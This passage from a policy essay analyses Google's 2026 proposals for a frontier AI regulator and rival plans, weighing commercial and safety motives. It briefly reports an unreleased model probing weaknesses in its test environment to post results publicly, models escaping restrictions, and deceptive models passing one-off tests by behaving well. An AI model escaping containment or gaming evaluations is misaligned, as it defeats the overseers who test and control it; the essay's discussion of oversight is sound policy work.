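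A company protecting its lead would have used the months around the code red to ask for rules that rivals would find hard to meet. There is no sign that Google did this either, although the lead was short and policy papers take a long time to write. If the chance of Google visibly changing its requests during such a short lead was 20 per cent under the commercial explanation and 5 per cent under each of the other two, then seeing no change is about 1.2 times (0.95 ÷ 0.8) as probable under either of those two as under the commercial one. This is weak evidence against the commercial explanation, and only against its two competitive forms, because a company that simply wants to avoid compliance costs has no reason to change its requests when it takes the lead.

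Hassabis did not change his message either. When Axios interviewed him that December, Google was doing better than at any time since ChatGPT's release, and he still warned that AI could go seriously wrong. His warnings do not seem to depend on how well Google is doing.

Congress twice declined to override state AI laws in 2025, which probably influenced Google's lobbying more than the race did. Google had wanted Congress to override those laws and put few binding rules in their place. That summer, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a provision from a budget bill. In December, Congress also left preemption out of the annual defence bill, despite pressure from President Trump. He then issued an order creating a task force to challenge state laws in court, but only Congress could override them all directly.

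By June 2026, the White House was negotiating a deal in which it would get preemption in return for supporting laws on children's online safety and deepfakes, according to Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws*. A separate bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have suspended state AI laws for three years and required certain developers to address risks before releasing their models. A company that still wanted a single national rulebook therefore had a good reason to offer some national rules. Google did not present the FARO as part of such a deal, and it left its view of preemption vague. But the failure of its original request explains the change of approach at least as well as Google's position in the race does.

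### The weeks before the white paper

CSIS links the Trump administration's new concern about frontier models to April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the administration was considering an order under which companies would release such models only "after they've been proven safe". The order Trump signed in June set up only voluntary testing before release. But less than two weeks later, the government stopped non-citizens from using Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's two most powerful models.

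| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts the release of Mythos |
| June 1 | Trump signs the order on frontier models |
| June 2 | OpenAI publishes a blueprint for federal regulation |
| June 12 | The government restricts access to Mythos and Fable |
| June 25 | Google proposes the FARO |
| July 14 | Hassabis proposes the Standards Body |
| July 17 | Bloomberg reports that the White House is reviewing a regulator modelled on FINRA |

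Google therefore published its white paper thirteen days after the restrictions began, probably while Anthropic was still negotiating its way out of them.

Google may have done this because it decided that frontier models had become dangerous enough to need a regulator. Or it may have preferred written rules to orders issued overnight, if the government was going to intervene anyway.

The white paper's introduction supports the first interpretation, since Google writes that recent advances in cybersecurity and biology have highlighted the need for safeguards. Mythos was new evidence of danger, and people at Google probably noticed it. After Mythos, Google DeepMind had also agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the Commerce Department, evaluate its models before release, although no law required this at the time.

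But several facts fit the second interpretation better. Google's main competitors made proposals of their own at almost the same time. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that OpenAI published its blueprint the day after the presidential order, in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. If each company had been persuaded by its own research, they would probably have reached this point at different times. A shock from Washington would affect them all together. (So would Mythos, which is why this is not conclusive.)

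Google's list of dangers also matches the government's worries more closely than it matches Google's own research. The administration was alarmed about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and those are the frontier risks that the FARO would measure. If Google had based the proposal on its own understanding of risk, misalignment should have been on the list.

Walker gave a third reason in the interview he recorded in July. He said it was time to "break the stalemate" between heavy regulation and none, and that people needed to trust AI. Google had surveyed more than sixty countries and found Americans the least optimistic about the technology. He said that without optimism, people don't invest in new tools or adopt them. He compared the FARO's approval to the Good Housekeeping seal, which an American magazine awards to consumer products it has tested. This is a sincere argument for regulation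 and also a commercial one, because a seal of approval helps sell the product.

The timing therefore slightly favours the commercial explanation over the research-problem explanation. The proposal was unsurprising under either, and it should count as evidence only once. If a commercially motivated proposal had a 0.6 chance of coming so soon after a government crackdown, and one motivated by the state of the science had a 0.4 chance, the timing favours the commercial explanation by a ratio of 1.5. The timing doesn't support the deferral explanation, because no international agreement was any closer in June 2026.

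The same reasoning does not apply to Hassabis. He had spent months briefing governments on his plan before he published it, so he must have started well before June 12. The crackdown cannot have given him the idea, though it may have prompted him to publish and certainly gave him a more attentive audience.

Two incidents in July tested whether new dangers change what Google asks for. OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had spent an hour looking for weaknesses in its closed test environment so that it could post a result on a public website, as one of its instructions required. Kahn reports that OpenAI stopped using the model until it had built new safeguards. The attack on Hugging Face became public the same month. Both incidents were examples of the danger that Google DeepMind's researchers had described, and both happened before release, when a developer would not yet have attested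 anything to the FARO. Walker spoke to Frazier soon afterwards and proposed no addition to the plan. The interview alone proves little, because a few days is too short for a large company to revise its policy. But if concern about risk was what changed Google's position in June, these incidents gave it a strong reason to go further.

### Hassabis's regulator and Amodei's

The heads of the leading laboratories agreed that outsiders should test frontier models before public release, but disagreed about who should make the final decision on release. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compares Dario Amodei's plan to the Federal Aviation Administration, the government agency that certifies aircraft. Amodei wants an agency that can block models from the start. Hassabis wants an industry-funded body that begins with voluntary reviews and may later control access to the American market.

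The research-problem explanation predicts Hassabis's order of events almost exactly, with voluntary tests first and compulsory tests later. If nobody has reliable tests yet, an agency with immediate power to block models would have to rely on poor evidence, and it would release dangerous models and block harmless ones. A commercial motive would also lead to a voluntary start, but it gives no reason to promise that the tests will become compulsory. Someone who sincerely holds the "not yet" view might be twice as likely to make that promise as someone with a commercial motive. That ratio applies to Hassabis, but Google's white paper contains no comparable promise about misalignment, so his essay is much weaker evidence about the company's lobbying.

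*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) calls the Hassabis plan "Google's proposal", and many readers probably also assumed it was Google's. Google gets some of the credit for a plan that would test models for deception, although Google's own plan would not require such tests.

Critics focused on FINRA, the model for both plans. Kahn collects several complaints about its record. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, says its fines are so low that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in investment disputes, studied FINRA's power to label high-risk brokers "restricted". FINRA labelled none in the first year, though SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. An AI regulator with the same habits would fail as the earlier two-company example suggests,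 because a company gains by cheating whenever the expected fine is smaller than the value of winning the race.

Others object to self-regulation as such. Carmi Levy, a technology analyst, called the plan a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry that was racing ahead regardless of harm. Axios reports a fear of regulatory capture, in which the companies end up controlling their regulator. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams that start-ups lack to get through a complicated certification. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, did accept the practical case for a voluntary start, but he wanted independent audits of compliance with the standards and a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory.

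Nguyen and colleagues offer the most detailed criticism. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and Tabassi the chief AI adviser at the government's standards institute, so they know both the classified and the technical side of testing. They compare a regulator funded by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took payment from the firms whose products they rated. FINRA tries to prevent this conflict of interest by giving public representatives a majority on its board, but these representatives can develop conflicts of their own over time.

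They would therefore divide the work according to who pays:

- Only money from outside the industry would fund the people who define what counts as safe.
- AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software.
- Research institutes and civil society groups with a record of serving the public would run the tests.

Some of their other proposals would help with misalignment in particular. They want companies to guarantee access to their models for several years, including models they use only internally. Companies now decide what outsiders may see at each release, so an evaluator who finds something embarrassing may not be invited back. They would also rather certify a company's procedures and monitor its models continuously than certify a model on a single day. Continuous monitoring has many more chances to catch a deceptive model, which could pass a one-off test by behaving well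 that day.

They agree with Walker that the science is immature. They write that there is no settled way to assess a frontier model and that early results deserve only provisional confidence. But they do not think these problems are a reason to delay, and they ask for a regulator with wider access. They share Google's doubts but have no frontier model to sell, and their conclusion undermines the claim that sincerely believing the science is immature leads naturally to leaving misalignment out.

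Frazier raised the charge of capture with Walker, asking whether the FARO might be a "regulatory moat". Walker answered that its designers should learn from the mistakes of earlier bodies, including how they chose their boards. He also said that standards have to change as fast as the technology, which requires people who work at its leading edge. This is a fair point about expertise, but it does not address the concern about funding, since a regulator can hire good engineers without letting their former employers fund the rules.

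The strongest defence of the FINRA model is the turnover at CAISI, the government's own testing body. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the job, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. An agency with the blocking power Amodei proposed would be exposed to the same politics. A body at some distance from the White House might keep its staff longer, and David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser and usually a critic of regulation, preferred that arrangement to direct government control. Kahn doubts that FINRA is the best model but thinks it may be the closest thing to regulation that this administration will accept. If he is right, Google's choice reflects what was politically possible and is weak evidence of what Google would have chosen freely.

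### Binding bills and a voluntary accord

Members of Congress have also proposed binding federal rules, including the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Google's position on these bills is unclear, so they are not yet evidence for or against any of the explanations.

An especially good test would be a rule that made developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. Such actions are close to what Google DeepMind means by misalignment, and a court could apply the rule by establishing what the model did, without a test of alignment. The rule would also fit the principle Google put to the administration in March 2025, that responsibility should depend on who has the most control. If Google opposed it, the company could hardly cite immature science, and cost would become the most likely reason.

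Voluntary commitments do much less to distinguish the three explanations, with a likelihood ratio of about 1. All three predict that Google would join an arrangement like the White House accord of September 2026, because a voluntary promise requires little of the company and refusing the president would be awkward.

Google could reveal more through its position on what outside auditors should examine. Audits of how a company restricts and monitors its own most powerful models would address misalignment at the stage where OpenAI's models escaped. If Google asks for audits to cover this, it will be asking the government for something it left out of its white paper. If it opposes this, its stated reasons will be better evidence of its motives than any voluntary promise.
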